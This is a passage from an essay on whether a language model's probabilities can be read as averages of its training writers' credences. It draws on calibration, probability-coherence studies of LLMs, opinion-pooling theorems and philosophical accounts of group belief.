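The same failure to combine evidence affects calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. One expert sees only the first coin and the other only the second, and each states the probability that both landed heads. An expert who sees a head says 0.5, and one who sees a tail says 0.

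| Coins | First expert | Second expert | Average | Two heads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Head, tail | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | no |
| Tail, head | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | no |
| Tail, tail | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Both experts are perfectly calibrated. Two heads come up half the time when either expert gives them a probability of 0.5, and never when either gives 0. The average of their probabilities is not calibrated, because two heads are certain when it is 0.5 and impossible when it is 0.25.

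Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that this happens in general, and the proof is short. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two experts' forecasts, which vary from case to case, and let $m=wp+(1-w)q$ be their average. Let $x$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and write $E$ for an average over all cases. If $p$ is calibrated, then $E[xp]=E[p^2]$, and likewise for $q$. It follows that

$$E[xm]=wE[p^2]+(1-w)E[q^2]=E[m^2]+w(1-w)E[(p-q)^2].$$

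If the average were calibrated too, $E[xm]$ would equal $E[m^2]$, and the last term would be zero. That happens only if one expert has all the weight or the two never disagree.

The last term is positive whenever they disagree, which means that the average forecasts are too close to the event's overall frequency and would improve if moved further from it. In the coin example, the overall frequency is 0.25, and the right answers are 0 and 1.

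The average is still more accurate than either expert, with a mean squared error of 0.094 over the four equally likely cases, compared with 0.125 for each expert. Averaging therefore improves accuracy here even though it damages calibration. An observer who saw both forecasts could do better than either expert or the average, because both experts forecast 0.5 only when there are two heads.

A base model can be perfectly calibrated about text and still be too cautious about the world. This would happen even if all the writers were calibrated forecasters who answered in proportion to their credences, and the model matched their writing exactly by weighting them equally.

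### Do models' incoherent probabilities refute the reading?

A fixed-weight average of coherent opinions is coherent. For example, if each writer's probabilities for a claim and its denial sum to 1, the averages also sum to 1. Researchers who have checked usually find that language models' probabilities are incoherent, although one might expect them to be coherent if they were averages over coherent writers.

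Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, such as a randomly chosen day in England being rainy and being cold. They asked separately for the probability of each event and of combinations of the two, then combined the answers into sums that must equal zero if the probabilities are coherent. One such sum is the probability of A, plus that of "B and not A", minus that of "A or B". The models' answers were incoherent in the way that people's are. The more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones, the further the sum rose above zero. Larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

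This pattern appears if a model's judgments all lean towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model multiplies each coherent probability by 0.8 and adds 0.1. Coherent values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 for the three terms become 0.42, 0.34 and 0.66, and adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.10 instead of zero. Zhu and Griffiths borrow this account from a theory of human judgment, in which people take a few mental samples of an event and combine them with a prior expectation.

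They conjecture that training to predict the next word has a similar effect. Their formula is an average over hidden probabilities, with weights that depend on the prompt, and it has the same form as the average over writers. If they are right, averaging produces the incoherence, so the incoherence is not evidence against averaging. But they concede that their data fit a rival theory equally well, in which random noise distorts each judgment.

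How researchers obtain a probability from a model also matters. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave systems 160 short texts, each of which falls under exactly one of three labels. For every label they asked whether it applied and whether it did not, then measured how far the sum of the two probabilities of "yes" was from 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, the average difference was 0.293 when they used token probabilities and 0.122 when they asked the model to state a probability. The token probabilities mostly summed to less than 1, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model favoured "no" to both questions. The stated probabilities tended to sum to slightly more than 1.

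Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial system that returns a probability instead of text, and its average miss was only 0.064. But when asked about the three labels one at a time, it gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average. Its answers were no more coherent when all the questions were in one request. When Jev was asked to choose among the three labels in a single question, its probabilities always summed to 1.

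Newer models do better on some tests. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its denial added up to almost exactly 1. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on the law of total probability, the rule behind the average over writers. One question was whether a textile plant will close, given the track records of three news sources, including a newspaper that may be careful or careless. A coherent model's probability of closure must equal the average of its probabilities of closure if the newspaper is careful and if it is careless, weighted by the probability it gives each case. With the correct figures, this average is $0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307$.

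Potash asked for each figure in a separate conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial inconsistencies that remained when he reworded the questions. The errors varied from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. Every model tended to be least accurate on the items where it was most inconsistent. But all seven models gave probabilities for the possible states of a hidden fact that summed to almost exactly 1.

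The failures are compatible with the averaging account, which doesn't imply that answers to different prompts must fit together. Suppose A gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.2, so they give its denial 0.1 and 0.8. Suppose also that people like A and B are equally likely to write after "Is it true?", but four in five of those who write after "Is it false?" resemble B. The model's probability is then 0.55 for the claim and $0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.8=0.66$ for its denial. These sum to 1.21, although both writers are coherent. Writers can also be incoherent in what they write, since some people say "no" to almost anything.

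On this defence, A and B could produce any sum from 0.3 to 1.7 with suitable weights, so nearly every result would fit the averaging account. Incoherent answers therefore neither refute nor support it. Also, if the weights change with every wording, the answers do not come from one group with one set of credences.

Coherent answers are no better as evidence that a model averages opinions. The textile plant is invented, so the training text contains no opinions about it for the model to average. Some of Potash's items state every number, so a model can pass them by doing the arithmetic. All of these tests also used systems that developers had adapted to follow instructions or answer questions, and an average over writers describes such systems only loosely.

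A fairer test would use a base model and keep the weight on each writer as constant as possible. Researchers could take a long passage by one identifiable author with consistent views, then follow it with a question about a claim in one prompt and a question about its denial in another. The passage should put nearly all the weight on that author, so the change of wording should shift it very little. If the two probabilities of "yes" still summed to a number as far from 1 as they do without the passage, that would count against reading the probabilities as averages of writers' opinions.

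## Can an average learn and decide as one mind would?

A person who gets new evidence revises her credences and then acts on the revised ones. An average with fixed weights doesn't learn this way, because the result depends on whether the members update on the evidence before or after their opinions are averaged. Changing the weights with the evidence solves this problem, and the weights a language model gives to different writers change within every document. Deciding is harder, because a decision depends on values as well as credences, and a group that averages both can reject an option that every member prefers.

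### The order of learning and averaging

The two writers from the earlier example each treat events A and B as independent, one with a credence of 0.9 in each event and the other with 0.1. When both learn that A has happened, neither changes their credence in B, so the equal-weight average for B is still 0.5.

Suppose someone averages their opinions before conditioning on A. The average gives A a probability of 0.5 and A and B together a probability of 0.41. Conditioning this average on A gives B a probability of 0.41/0.5, or 0.82. The people and the evidence are the same as before, but the answer is 0.82 instead of 0.5.

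The two answers differ because one writer expected A and the other did not. Conditioning the average on A moves it towards the writer who was right about A, while conditioning each writer's probabilities first and then averaging them with fixed weights ignores who was right. Pettigrew cites Madansky's 1964 theorem that, with fixed weights, the two methods give the same answer only if one writer has all the weight, the writers gave A the same probability, or they agree on how likely B is given A.

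A single person has only one set of credences, so she never faces this choice of order. Dietrich and List point out that a panel can be manipulated through this choice. Someone who knows that A has happened could get the figure he prefers by choosing whether to tell the experts before or after they pool their opinions. He may mean no harm and only want to improve the panel's opinion.

### External Bayesianity

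A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if updating each member's opinion on some evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating the pooled opinion on that evidence. Dietrich and List represent the evidence by a number $L(\omega)$ for each possible world $\omega$, the probability of getting that evidence if $\omega$ is the actual world. Updating multiplies the probability of each world by $L(\omega)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Learning A for certain is the extreme case, in which $L$ is 1 in every world where A happens and 0 everywhere else.

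Geometric pools are externally Bayesian because their weights sum to 1. If every member multiplies by $L$ before pooling, the product becomes

$$(P_1L)^{w_1}\cdots(P_nL)^{w_n}=P_1^{w_1}\cdots P_n^{w_n}\,L^{w_1+\dots+w_n}=P_1^{w_1}\cdots P_n^{w_n}\,L,$$

which is what the group gets by pooling first and multiplying by $L$ afterwards. In the example, the equal geometric pool gives all four combinations of A and B a probability of 0.25. Conditioning on A then gives B 0.5, and so does pooling 0.9 and 0.1 after both writers have learned A.

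A linear pool is externally Bayesian only if one member has all the weight. Some variants of geometric pooling are also externally Bayesian. Their weights depend on the members' opinions but stay the same when everybody updates on the same evidence.

Dietrich and List think the requirement is reasonable only if everyone learns the same thing. If ten experts each hold separate private evidence of equal strength, an externally Bayesian rule would count the ten pieces as one. For such cases they recommend multiplying the probabilities without weights. This meets a different requirement, that the result be the same whether one expert learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards.

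### A company that bets on its average

In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) show how a group can lose money by averaging with fixed weights. The board of their imaginary company, Acme Corp, cares only about expected profit and bets according to the equally weighted average of its members' credences. Half the board gives a planned anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a planned balloon factory 1/3. The other half gives them 1/3 and 2/3. Every member thinks the two outcomes are independent.

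A stockbroker offers the board a bet that costs 20,000 dollars and repays 37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both halves of the board give this a probability of 5/9, so the bet looks worth about 20,560 dollars and the board takes it. A year later the anvil factory has failed, and the stockbroker offers a second bet that costs 18,000 dollars and repays 37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board's average credence in that is 1/2, so the second bet looks worth 18,500 dollars and the board takes it. If the anvil factory had succeeded, she would have offered the same terms on the balloon factory's success, with the same result.

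| Anvil factory | Balloon factory | One-factory bet repays | Follow-up bet repays | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | succeeds | 37 | 0 | −1 |
| fails | fails | 0 | 37 | −1 |
| succeeds | fails | 37 | 0 | −1 |
| succeeds | succeeds | 0 | 37 | −1 |

*Amounts are in thousands of dollars. The board pays 38 in every case.*

The board loses 1,000 dollars whatever happens, and would even if the stockbroker explained her plan in advance, provided the board kept to its policy. She could not have guaranteed a loss for any member who bet on their own credences, because each of them would have refused one of the two possible follow-up bets.

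The board mistakenly changed its mind for no reason. When it took the one-factory bet, its averages implied that the balloon factory had a 5/9 chance of succeeding if the anvil factory failed. After the anvil factory failed, the board bet as if that chance were 1/2. A person who had conditioned on the failure would have valued the follow-up bet at about $16,400 and turned it down.

Geometric pooling protects the board but makes it refuse a bet that every member would like to accept. Every member thinks the chance of exactly one success is 5/9. The pooled opinion gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4, and therefore gives exactly one success a probability of 1/2, so the one-factory bet looks worth only 18,500 dollars to the board. Russell and colleagues prove that if a rule for two people treats them equally and gives the same answer whether they condition before or after pooling,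 it must sometimes depart from a probability on which they agree. They also prove that no rule can give the same answer in either order and satisfy eventwise independence, unless it copies one member.

The story shows that a board with this policy does not act on a single coherent set of credences over time. That is a serious failing in a believer, since guiding action is a large part of what credences do. But it does not make 5/9 or 1/2 a wrong summary of the board's opinion at the time, and a group that publishes its average without trading on it can't lose money to a stockbroker this way.

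### Rewarding members who expected the evidence

Conditioning a linear pool always gives another linear pool of the members' updated credences, but with new weights. This follows from the definition of conditional probability:

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{\sum_i w_iP_i(A)\,P_i(B\mid A)}{\sum_j w_jP_j(A)}=\sum_i w_i'\,P_i(B\mid A),\qquad w_i'=\frac{w_iP_i(A)}{\sum_j w_jP_j(A)}.$$

Each member's new weight is the old weight times the probability the member gave to what happened, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. Pettigrew credits the rule to Howard Raiffa's 1968 textbook on decision analysis. In the example, the weight of the writer who gave A 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the other writer's weight falls to 0.1. If they learn A and we then average their credences in B with these weights, we get $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$, the same as before.

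The rule would also have saved Acme. After the anvil factory failed, the members who had given that failure a probability of 2/3 would together have a weight of 2/3, and the board's credence in the balloon factory's success would be $2/3\times2/3+1/3\times1/3=5/9$. The board would take the one-factory bet, which all its members favour, and refuse the follow-up.

The impossibility proofs don't apply to reweighting because Russell and colleagues consider rules that use only the members' current credences, and reweighting also requires a record of what each member expected earlier. In one of their own proposals, a group could fix a set of credences at the start, perhaps the average of its members' credences at that time, and afterwards condition it on whatever all of them are certain of. If the group starts with that average and its members change their minds only by conditioning on shared evidence,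 this gives the same credences as reweighting.

Pettigrew identifies four claims that usually cannot all be true: individuals should condition on evidence, groups should too, a group's credences are weighted averages of its members' credences, and the weights stay fixed. He gives up the fixed weights. Hannes Leitgeb keeps them and has both the individuals and the group update by a rule other than conditioning.

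Julia Staffel objects that the weights may change much too fast. Suppose two polling experts, Nate and Ann, have been equally accurate throughout their careers and have equal weights. Ann then gives some claim a credence of 0.8, Nate gives it 0.2, and it turns out to be true. Ann's weight rises to 0.8. If she gives the next claim 0.9 and Nate gives it 0.1, the group's credence is 0.74, so Nate's long record has little effect.

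Pettigrew agrees that this is counterintuitive but replies that the shift is easily undone. If Nate gives the next true claim 0.8 and Ann gives it 0.2, their weights are equal again. He adds that a single rational person's credences shift in the same way. Suppose you know that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and you have seen 500 heads and 500 tails. Your credence is split evenly between the two possibilities, but one more head raises your credence in the 80% coin to 0.8. Your credence that the next toss will land heads is a linear pool of 0.2 and 0.8, with weights that change on each toss.

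The comparison works well for the coin because exactly one of the two possibilities is true. The formula treats each weight as the probability that this member's credences are the correct ones. Nate and Ann may both be decent forecasters with partly mistaken credences, and a single claim is little evidence of which of them is more skilled, so Staffel's objection is reasonable if the weights are meant to measure expertise. Pettigrew suggests that the weights might encode reliability, though he says his argument doesn't need them to have any natural meaning. The formula is right for a text of unknown authorship, though, because exactly one of the candidate writers wrote it.

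Reweighting also needs more than one number from each member. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and Beatrice has seen 3 heads in 10. Both give heads a probability of 0.3 on the next toss, so any average of the two is also 0.3. If the next ten tosses all land heads and each sets their probability to the share of heads seen so far, Ahmed moves to 0.36 and Beatrice to 0.65. The average of 0.3 does not determine whose update the group's should resemble.

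Babic and colleagues propose that groups combine evidence instead of credences, and they prove that this method gives the same result in either order. If Ahmed and Beatrice watched different tosses, together they have seen 33 heads in 110. Any tosses they both saw would count only once. Someone who knows only the two figures of 0.3 cannot apply the method, but Babic and colleagues offer it in such cases as a standard for judging which combinations are reasonable.

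### Is a language model one learner?

An ideal base model already reweights its writers within a document, because the weights $P(w\mid c)$ change by Bayes' rule as the context grows. Suppose the two writers each wrote half of the training text and affirmed each claim with a frequency equal to their credence in it. After a sentence affirming A, the model would assign a probability of 0.82 to a sentence affirming B and 0.18 to one denying it.

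This makes the model a single learner in one respect. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply into one probability distribution over whole texts, and each prediction is that distribution conditioned on the text so far. A stockbroker betting with the model on how a document will continue could not set the Acme trap. It also doesn't matter that the probabilities are averages, since the credences of a person who is unsure of a coin's bias are averages too.

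But any program that assigns coherent probabilities to texts would pass this test, including a table that lists how common each text is. Passing it shows that the program's probabilities for texts are consistent, and most people mean much more than that by learning.

Also, the model conditions on somebody having written that A is true, while the two writers in the example conditioned on A itself. If an editor made both writers open their articles with the news of A, the opening would not indicate which of them wrote it, and the model's probability of B would stay at 0.5. That is correct as a prediction of what the article will say, but someone who started from the averaged credences and learned that A was true would still move to 0.82.

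The revised weights also last only as long as the document. In a new context, they return to the writers' shares of the training text, unless developers train the model further. Suppose Acme replaced its board with an ideal model of its members' writing and asked it about each bet in a fresh conversation. If the question about the balloon factory did not mention the anvils, the model would give 1/2, and the company would lose its 1,000 dollars again. If the prompt opened with a member's report of the anvil failure, the model would give 5/9. Real networks fall short of this ideal even within one context. Bigelow and colleagues found that each extra example moved their models less than the one before.

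### Agreement for opposite reasons

A mind needs values as well as credences to make decisions. In the standard theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the act's expected utility, and she chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

If the members of a group have the same values, averaging their credences serves them well in one-off decisions. Pettigrew points out that the group's expected utility for any act is then a weighted average of the members' expected utilities, so the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. That guarantee fails when their values differ.

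Suppose Ana and Ben are thinking of moving to a street that will become either lively or quiet. Ana wants a lively street, Ben wants a quiet one, and each is fairly sure the street will turn out the way they want. Staying where they are is worth 0 to both.

| | Credence that the street will be lively | Value of moving if lively | Value of moving if quiet | Expected utility of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
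| Ana | 0.9 | 1 | −3 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.1 | −3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both want to move, but a household that averages their credences and their values would stay. Whatever happens to the street, one of them will gain a little from moving and the other will lose a lot, and each expects to be the one who gains.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, prove that other ways of combining the opinions don't solve the problem. They assume that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and never chooses an act if everyone prefers another. Under these conditions, the group's beliefs must always be those of one particular member.

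Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, starts from preferences. Each member's preferences, and the group's, must fit some credences and some values. The group must also respect unanimity, a requirement called the Pareto principle. In its weak form, the group prefers an act if every member strictly prefers it. In its strong form, it is enough that some members prefer it and the others are indifferent. Under some technical assumptions, the weak form allows only dictatorships, where the group's preferences are those of one member. The strong form rules out even these, since a dictator is sometimes indifferent between two acts when the other members are not.

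The technical assumptions require, roughly, that no member's credences or values are a combination of the other members'. Mongin's 1993 working paper of the same title gives an example in which the group has a solution because this assumption fails. The impossibility under the strong form also does not hold if all the members have the same credences or all have the same values.

### Which agreements should a group respect?

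Mongin reports that some writers responded to these results by giving up the Pareto principle, and others by no longer requiring groups to maximise expected utility. He himself later judged the principle much too broad. In a paper he wrote in 1997, Mongin (2016) calls agreement like Ana and Ben's "spurious unanimity" and argues that a group has no duty to preserve it. Qu describes a similar case from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, in which two people agree to fight a duel because each expects to gain at the other's expense.

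Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler narrow the principle so that a group must follow its members only where they agree about the relevant probabilities. Ana and Ben disagree about the street, so their household can stay put. With this restriction, the impossibility result becomes an argument for linear pooling, because the group's credences and values must both be linear averages of the members'.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) criticizes even the narrower principle, since people may agree on a probability only because they know different things. In the earlier example, two experts each see one of two fair coins. When both coins land heads, each expert gives two heads a probability of 0.5. Both would pay 40 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 if the coins did not both land heads, even though their combined information shows that the ticket is worthless. The paper calls such cases "complementary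 ignorance", a term it takes from Mongin and Pivato.

These results don't show that an average cannot be a belief. A third person with a credence of 0.5 that the street is lively, who valued moving at −1 whether or not it was, would be consistent in refusing to move. She would disagree with Ana and Ben about the move, but a person can have beliefs without deferring to preferences that others share. The theorems do limit how far she could represent the members, because she can't respect all their shared choices unless her credences always match those of one member.

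A base model that learned from the couple's writing would face no such conflict, because it would average their conclusions directly. It would give "yes" a probability of 1 when asked whether they should move, since both of them would write that, and 0.5 when asked whether the street will be lively. A decision-maker's answer about moving should follow from its credences and values, but the model's would not follow from the credences and values that a reader could collect from its other answers.

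Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, studies groups that meet two requirements of rationality: they maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule. He proves that if a group's aggregation rule is continuous and respects a minimal form of unanimity, the group can meet both requirements only by combining its members' values linearly and their credences geometrically. Averaging both linearly meets only one of the requirements. On his account, a group that wants to learn and decide like one rational person should not use a linear opinion pool with fixed weights.

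Such results describe what a rational group's beliefs would have to be like, without implying that any group has them. An earlier paper, *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich 2008), treats the collective as a "virtual agent" with beliefs of its own and adds that it is "typically a construction", so no real person need hold those beliefs. Dietrich requires this agent to be rational because groups act on such beliefs. A rule that passes every test in this literature therefore makes it convenient to treat a group as one believer, but showing that the group is one believer takes further argument.

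### Can every member gain from an average?

Lee and colleagues, who compared linear pools to a random dictatorship, also ask whether members would be better off inside a pool. They treat any probability distribution over outcomes as an agent, including each author in a model's training text, and assume that an agent favours the outcomes it predicts. An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that it gave to that outcome. It gains from joining a pool if its expected welfare is higher when the pool produces the outcomes than when it produces them itself. For an agent with distribution $P_i$ and a pool $P$, the gain is

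$$\Delta_i=\sum_o P(o)\log P_i(o)-\sum_o P_i(o)\log P_i(o).$$

A and B from earlier answer "yes" 90% and 20% of the time, so a pool that weights them equally answers "yes" 55% of the time. A's expected welfare is −0.33 when A writes the answers and −1.09 when they come from the pool. B's falls from −0.50 to −0.99. Both are worse off because the pool often gives the answer they rarely would, which is "no" for A and "yes" for B.

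Lee and colleagues prove that no linear pool can make one member better off without making another worse off. The gain can also be written as

$$\Delta_i=H(P_i)-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. An average is at least as spread out as its members are on average. If we average the gains using the members' weights, the result therefore cannot be positive, so the members cannot all gain.

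Geometric pools can do better than linear ones when there are at least three outcomes. Suppose two writers both answer "yes" 80% of the time. The first answers "no" 19% of the time and "maybe" 1%, and the second answers "no" 1% and "maybe" 19%. Their geometric pool gives "yes" a probability of about 0.90 and the other two answers about 0.05 each. Each writer's expected welfare rises from −0.54 under their own probabilities to −0.51, because the pool makes the answer they both prefer more likely. Their linear pool gives "yes" 0.8 and the other answers 0.1 each, which lowers each writer's expected welfare to −0.81. With only two outcomes, two writers who disagree cannot both gain under a geometric pool either.

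Lee and colleagues conclude that compositions of agents are "inherently unstable" under linear pooling, and they build the rest of their theory on geometric pools. Their conclusion depends on equating what an agent predicts with what it wants. A forecaster who gives a storm a 90% chance does not necessarily want one. Equating the two makes more sense for a writer, whose probabilities describe what he or she chooses to write. But it implies that a writer is always best off if the pool gives only his or her most common answer, and someone who answers "no" one time in ten may prefer that variety to a pool that always answers "yes".

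The result is compatible with Pettigrew's accuracy argument for linear pools because the two measure different things. Pettigrew uses each member's credences to estimate how accurate the group's credences will be, while Lee and colleagues draw outcomes from the pool and score them by each member's probabilities. A group could therefore choose a linear pool as the fairest statement of its opinions even if every member would prefer outcomes drawn from their own probabilities.

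Stability would matter if the members could leave, but the writers of a training text cannot, and most never knew they were included. Lee and colleagues caution that the components in their theory need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model. Requiring a linear pool to benefit all its members before it counts as a belief would also rule out ordinary uncertainty. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads 20% or 80% of the time has a credence of 0.5 in heads, and by this measure both hypotheses do worse in that average than alone.

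## When does a group itself believe something?

Theorems about pooling describe how a rational group's credences would behave, but they don't determine which groups have credences. Under the weakest test philosophers have proposed for group belief, any summary of the members' opinions is the group's opinion, so an average over writers qualifies fairly easily. Stronger tests require the members to have agreed on a view, or to have some way of reaching decisions and acting on them, and the writers of a training text don't meet either requirement.

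### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

People say that a jury thinks a defendant is innocent, that teenagers like Facebook and that the markets expect a share price to fall. List argues in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* that such sentences can mean quite different things, because they may describe aggregate, common or corporate attitudes.

An aggregate attitude summarizes the members' attitudes according to some rule. If the rule is majority voting, the group believes whatever most members believe. If the rule is the linear average, the group's credence in a claim is the average of its members' credences, so every linear opinion pool is an aggregate attitude by definition. List adds that ascribing such an attitude to a group doesn't commit us to treating the group as an agent. The members need not know one another or do anything together. For example, people born in the same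 year have an average opinion on every subject they have opinions about.

Aggregate attitudes also depend on the rule used to combine individual ones. List cites the political scientist William Riker, who argued that there is no "will of the people" apart from the voting procedure that produces it. The three epidemiologists who assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 to the eradication of polio have an average credence of 0.5 and a median of 0.6, and neither number is more truly their opinion than the other.

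A common attitude is one that every member of a group holds, that every member believes the others hold, that every member believes the others believe everyone holds, and so on without end. Such attitudes keep banknotes valuable, but they can be hard to create. Suppose two generals on separate hills can win only by attacking together, and their one messenger may be captured on the way. A general who sends a plan can't be sure it arrived, and if the other sends a confirmation, he can't be sure it arrived either. However often the messenger gets through, they never reach a common belief that both will attack.

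A pooled credence can become a common attitude if the members all adopt it as their own in front of one another, as a panel might at the end of a meeting. The pool then describes a credence that each member holds individually.

A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent, so the members need not share it. List gives the example of a state that acts on what its intelligence services have found out, although most citizens have never thought about the matter. Courts, companies and universities can have corporate attitudes, but the people who happen to be in Times Square at noon cannot, because they do not form an agent.

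### Summaries of what members believe

Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that talk of a group's beliefs and emotions is "plainly metaphorical". On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist it. The view works best for sentences such as "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil", an example from Pettigrew's *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2022). That sentence means that most Russians thought he was evil, and doesn't imply that they reached this view together.

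Even when a claim about a group's belief summarizes its members' beliefs, it can be unclear which members count and how many must agree. "Russia" means the whole population in the claim that Russia believed Rasputin was evil, but it means a few diplomats in a claim about what Russia expected from the peace talks of 1917. Pettigrew would hesitate to say that Russia believed Rasputin was evil if the Russians who thought so had outnumbered those who thought him good by only one person. He would also be more willing to ascribe the belief if 70% held it and the rest were undecided than if the rest thought Rasputin was good.

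Unlike a count of believers, an average of credences reflects that difference. If believers have a credence of 1, undecided people 0.5 and disbelievers 0, the average is 0.85 when the other 30% are undecided and 0.70 when they disagree. In this respect, the average describes opinion better than the percentage of believers does. But it does not fit Quinton's own definition, which requires all or most members to have the attitude. For example, none of the epidemiologists has a credence of 0.5. Their group has that credence only under the broader idea of an aggregate attitude, which allows any rule for combining members' attitudes.

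Pettigrew also shows that a group's beliefs about the evidence can support a conclusion that none of its members believes. In his example, 100 testers watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through 100 safety tests, and they all know that the batch is safe if and only if it passes every test. Each tester is convinced that the batch passed 99 of the tests and is unsure about one, which is different for each tester. No tester believes that the batch is safe, but for any given test, 99 of the 100 believe that the batch passed it. Pettigrew thinks it is correct to say that the group believes the batch is safe.

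A linear pool gives a less confident answer. Suppose each tester thinks the test they doubt has a 0.5 probability of being a pass and is certain that the rest are passes. Each then has a credence of 0.5 that the batch is safe, so the average is also 0.5, even though the average credence in each single pass is 0.995. The pool reflects each tester's conclusion about the batch but not what they could work out together by comparing notes.

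### Agreeing to hold a view

Margaret Gilbert argues that a group can believe something that none of its members believes. In the 1987 version of her account, a group believes a claim if and only if its members have each openly and intentionally expressed a willingness to accept the claim jointly with the others, and this is common knowledge among them. She later described the members as jointly committed to act, as far as possible, like a single body that believes the claim.

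A hiring committee fits this account well. Pettigrew imagines one whose three members rank four candidates as follows, with 1 as the best.

| | Agnes | Bethany | Caleb | Dragan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

After discussion, the committee agrees to present Caleb as the best candidate because he is the only one whom nobody ranked last. None of the members thinks that Caleb is best, but it seems right to say that the committee does. Pettigrew accepts this verdict but doubts that joint acceptance explains group belief in general. If the rules had forbidden discussion and required the committee to choose the candidate with the lowest total, it would have picked Agnes. The committee would then have believed in one sense that Caleb was best and in another that Agnes was.

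Critics object that a group's members can choose what to accept, whereas nobody can simply choose to believe something. Gilbert replies that philosophers think belief must be involuntary only because they take individuals as their model. Jennifer Lackey supports the objection with a story about the tobacco company Philip Morris. Its executives have all seen conclusive evidence that cigarette smoke contains carcinogens, and they all believe it. They then agree to take the opposite as the company's view, because it would be good for business if the company could deny the danger honestly. Lackey concludes that Gilbert's account is wrong, because it implies that the company now believes its denial and so isn't lying when it publishes it.

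A defender of Gilbert could also require the members to think that their procedure is a good way to find the truth, which the executives obviously do not. Pettigrew instead allows that a company with suitably designed rules would in one sense believe the denial, but he holds that it would still be liable for the harm. He compares it to a host who has seen half of a text message warning that one of the bottles in the fridge contains white spirit, and who pours a guest a drink without reading the rest. This explains why the company would be to blame, but the company would still seem to be lying, so Lackey's objection still has force against the original account.

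On Gilbert's account, a group can hold a pooled credence. If the three epidemiologists openly agree to speak and act together as a body that is 50% sure, 0.5 becomes their joint view even though each of them privately disagrees. If they had agreed on 0.6, that would have been their joint view instead. But if a journalist averages their published figures without asking them, they have no joint view, because they never agreed to one.

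### Believing on compatible grounds

Under Lackey's own theory, the Group Agent Account, a group believes a claim when a significant percentage of its members believe it and their combined grounds for believing it are not substantively incoherent. The tobacco company meets both conditions. Its executives all believe, on the same evidence, that smoke contains carcinogens, so the company believes it too and its denial is a lie.

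Pettigrew objects to Lackey's account with an imaginary field of science that has two rival theories. Half the scientists think that the first theory is simpler, that the second explains more, and that simplicity matters more than explanatory power. The other half think that the second theory is simpler, that the first explains more, and that explanatory power matters more. So they all accept the first theory, but the two halves' reasons contradict each other at every point. Lackey's account implies that the scientific community does not believe the theory. Yet the community funds research that makes sense only if the theory is true, gives the theory the most space in textbooks and hires people who know the mathematics it requires. The obvious explanation is that the community believes the theory.

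Lackey argues that a belief with such incoherent grounds could not guide a group's deliberation and that nobody could evaluate it rationally. If new evidence showed that the first theory was even simpler but explained even less, half the scientists would have better grounds for their belief and the other half worse. Pettigrew replies that the community could still reason from its belief, for example when choosing a speaker for a conference. One could also evaluate the belief by checking how often the field had been right when its members were divided in this way. These replies seem sufficient for decisions that need only the conclusion. The community would still have trouble explaining why it accepted the theory, because half its members would reject any reason it gave.

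A pooled credence contains no information about the reasons behind it. If every scientist gave the theory a probability of 0.9, the average would be 0.9 whether or not their reasons agreed, so no one could tell from the average whether Lackey's condition was met.

Hidden beliefs are another difficulty for Lackey. List describes a crowd in which everyone can see that the emperor has no clothes but thinks that everyone else believes he is beautifully dressed. Taken literally, Lackey's conditions imply that the crowd believes the emperor is naked, although nothing the crowd does reflects that belief. A language model trained on what these people wrote would learn that the clothes were beautiful. List also mentions a similar real case, a survey suggesting that in 1968 most white American adults greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation.

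### Groups organised to act

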